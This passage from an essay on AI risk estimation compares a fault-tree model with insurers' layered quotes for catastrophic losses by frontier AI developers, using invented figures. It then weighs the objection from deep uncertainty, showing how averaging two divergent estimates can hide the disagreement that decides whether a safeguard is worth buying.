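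The table gives an invented example. The justified price is 3.33% plus 2.40 times the expected loss, the line that Bodoff and Gan fitted to hurricane bonds. The example assumes that any loss reaching a layer uses up the whole layer.

| Layer of loss | Tree's yearly chance | Price the tree justifies | Insurers' quote | Chance the quote implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100–200 million | 2% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
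| $200–500 million | 1% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| $500 million–1 billion | 0.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 0.9% |

The insurers' implied probabilities match the tree's for the two lower layers but are three times as high for the top layer. They seem to expect that almost any loss above $200 million would also exceed $500 million. That would make sense if a single fault could spread to thousands of customers at once, so the modellers should check whether their tree includes such a path.

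The gap might instead be an extra loading for large, unfamiliar losses. To find out, the modellers could ask for a second quote on the top layer, this time excluding faults shared by many customers. If the price falls to 4.1%, the shared faults explain the gap. The insurer ties up the same capital under both contracts, so subtracting one quote from the other mostly cancels the charge for capital. The chance of a loss from shared faults is then about (5.5% − 4.1%) ÷ 2.40, or 0.6% a year. If the exclusion barely changes the price, either the gap is mostly loading or the insurers have some other path to a loss in mind, which further exclusions could test.

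A quote below the justified price would also be ambiguous, because the tree might overstate the risk or the insurers might have overlooked part of it.

The insurers should give their first quotes before they see the tree, because otherwise they may simply add a margin to its figures. They should also have money at stake, unlike the insurers who told Trout what they might charge frontier developers. At the quoted rates, buying $10 million of real cover in each layer would cost $1.95 million a year, about half the cost of the Treasury's terrorism programme in its cheapest years. Purchases this small would also need little capital, so a capital shortage would distort the prices less.

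Both sets of numbers could eventually be tested against insurance claims. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against smaller, more common disasters for this reason. Even the lowest layer in the example would give results slowly, since five developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of such a loss, would together have one every ten years on average. Adding layers for losses of $1 million or $10 million would provide evidence sooner, though mostly about ordinary accidents.

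### The objection from deep uncertainty

Some critics think any number these methods produce is misleading when the uncertainty is this deep. Carpenter and colleagues, who want to estimate AI risks, accept that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to test it against, and that adding detail to a poorly founded model can make it look more accurate than it is.

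*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to use rough probabilities, but it does not make them more accurate.

Some decisions do not need an accurate probability. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster. It is worth buying, on average, if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $50 million. If the tree gives 0.2% and the market price implies 3%, the safeguard is worth buying whichever estimate is right. If the tree gives 0.01% and the price implies 1%, the decision depends on which estimate is right. The geometric mean of those two estimates is exactly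 0.1%, so publishing only the mean would hide the disagreement that matters most to the decision.

Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for keeping several risk models and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of total damage but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, and that shared result could be enough to act on. Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those with more accurate past predictions, which they can do because they find out every day whether their forecasts were right.
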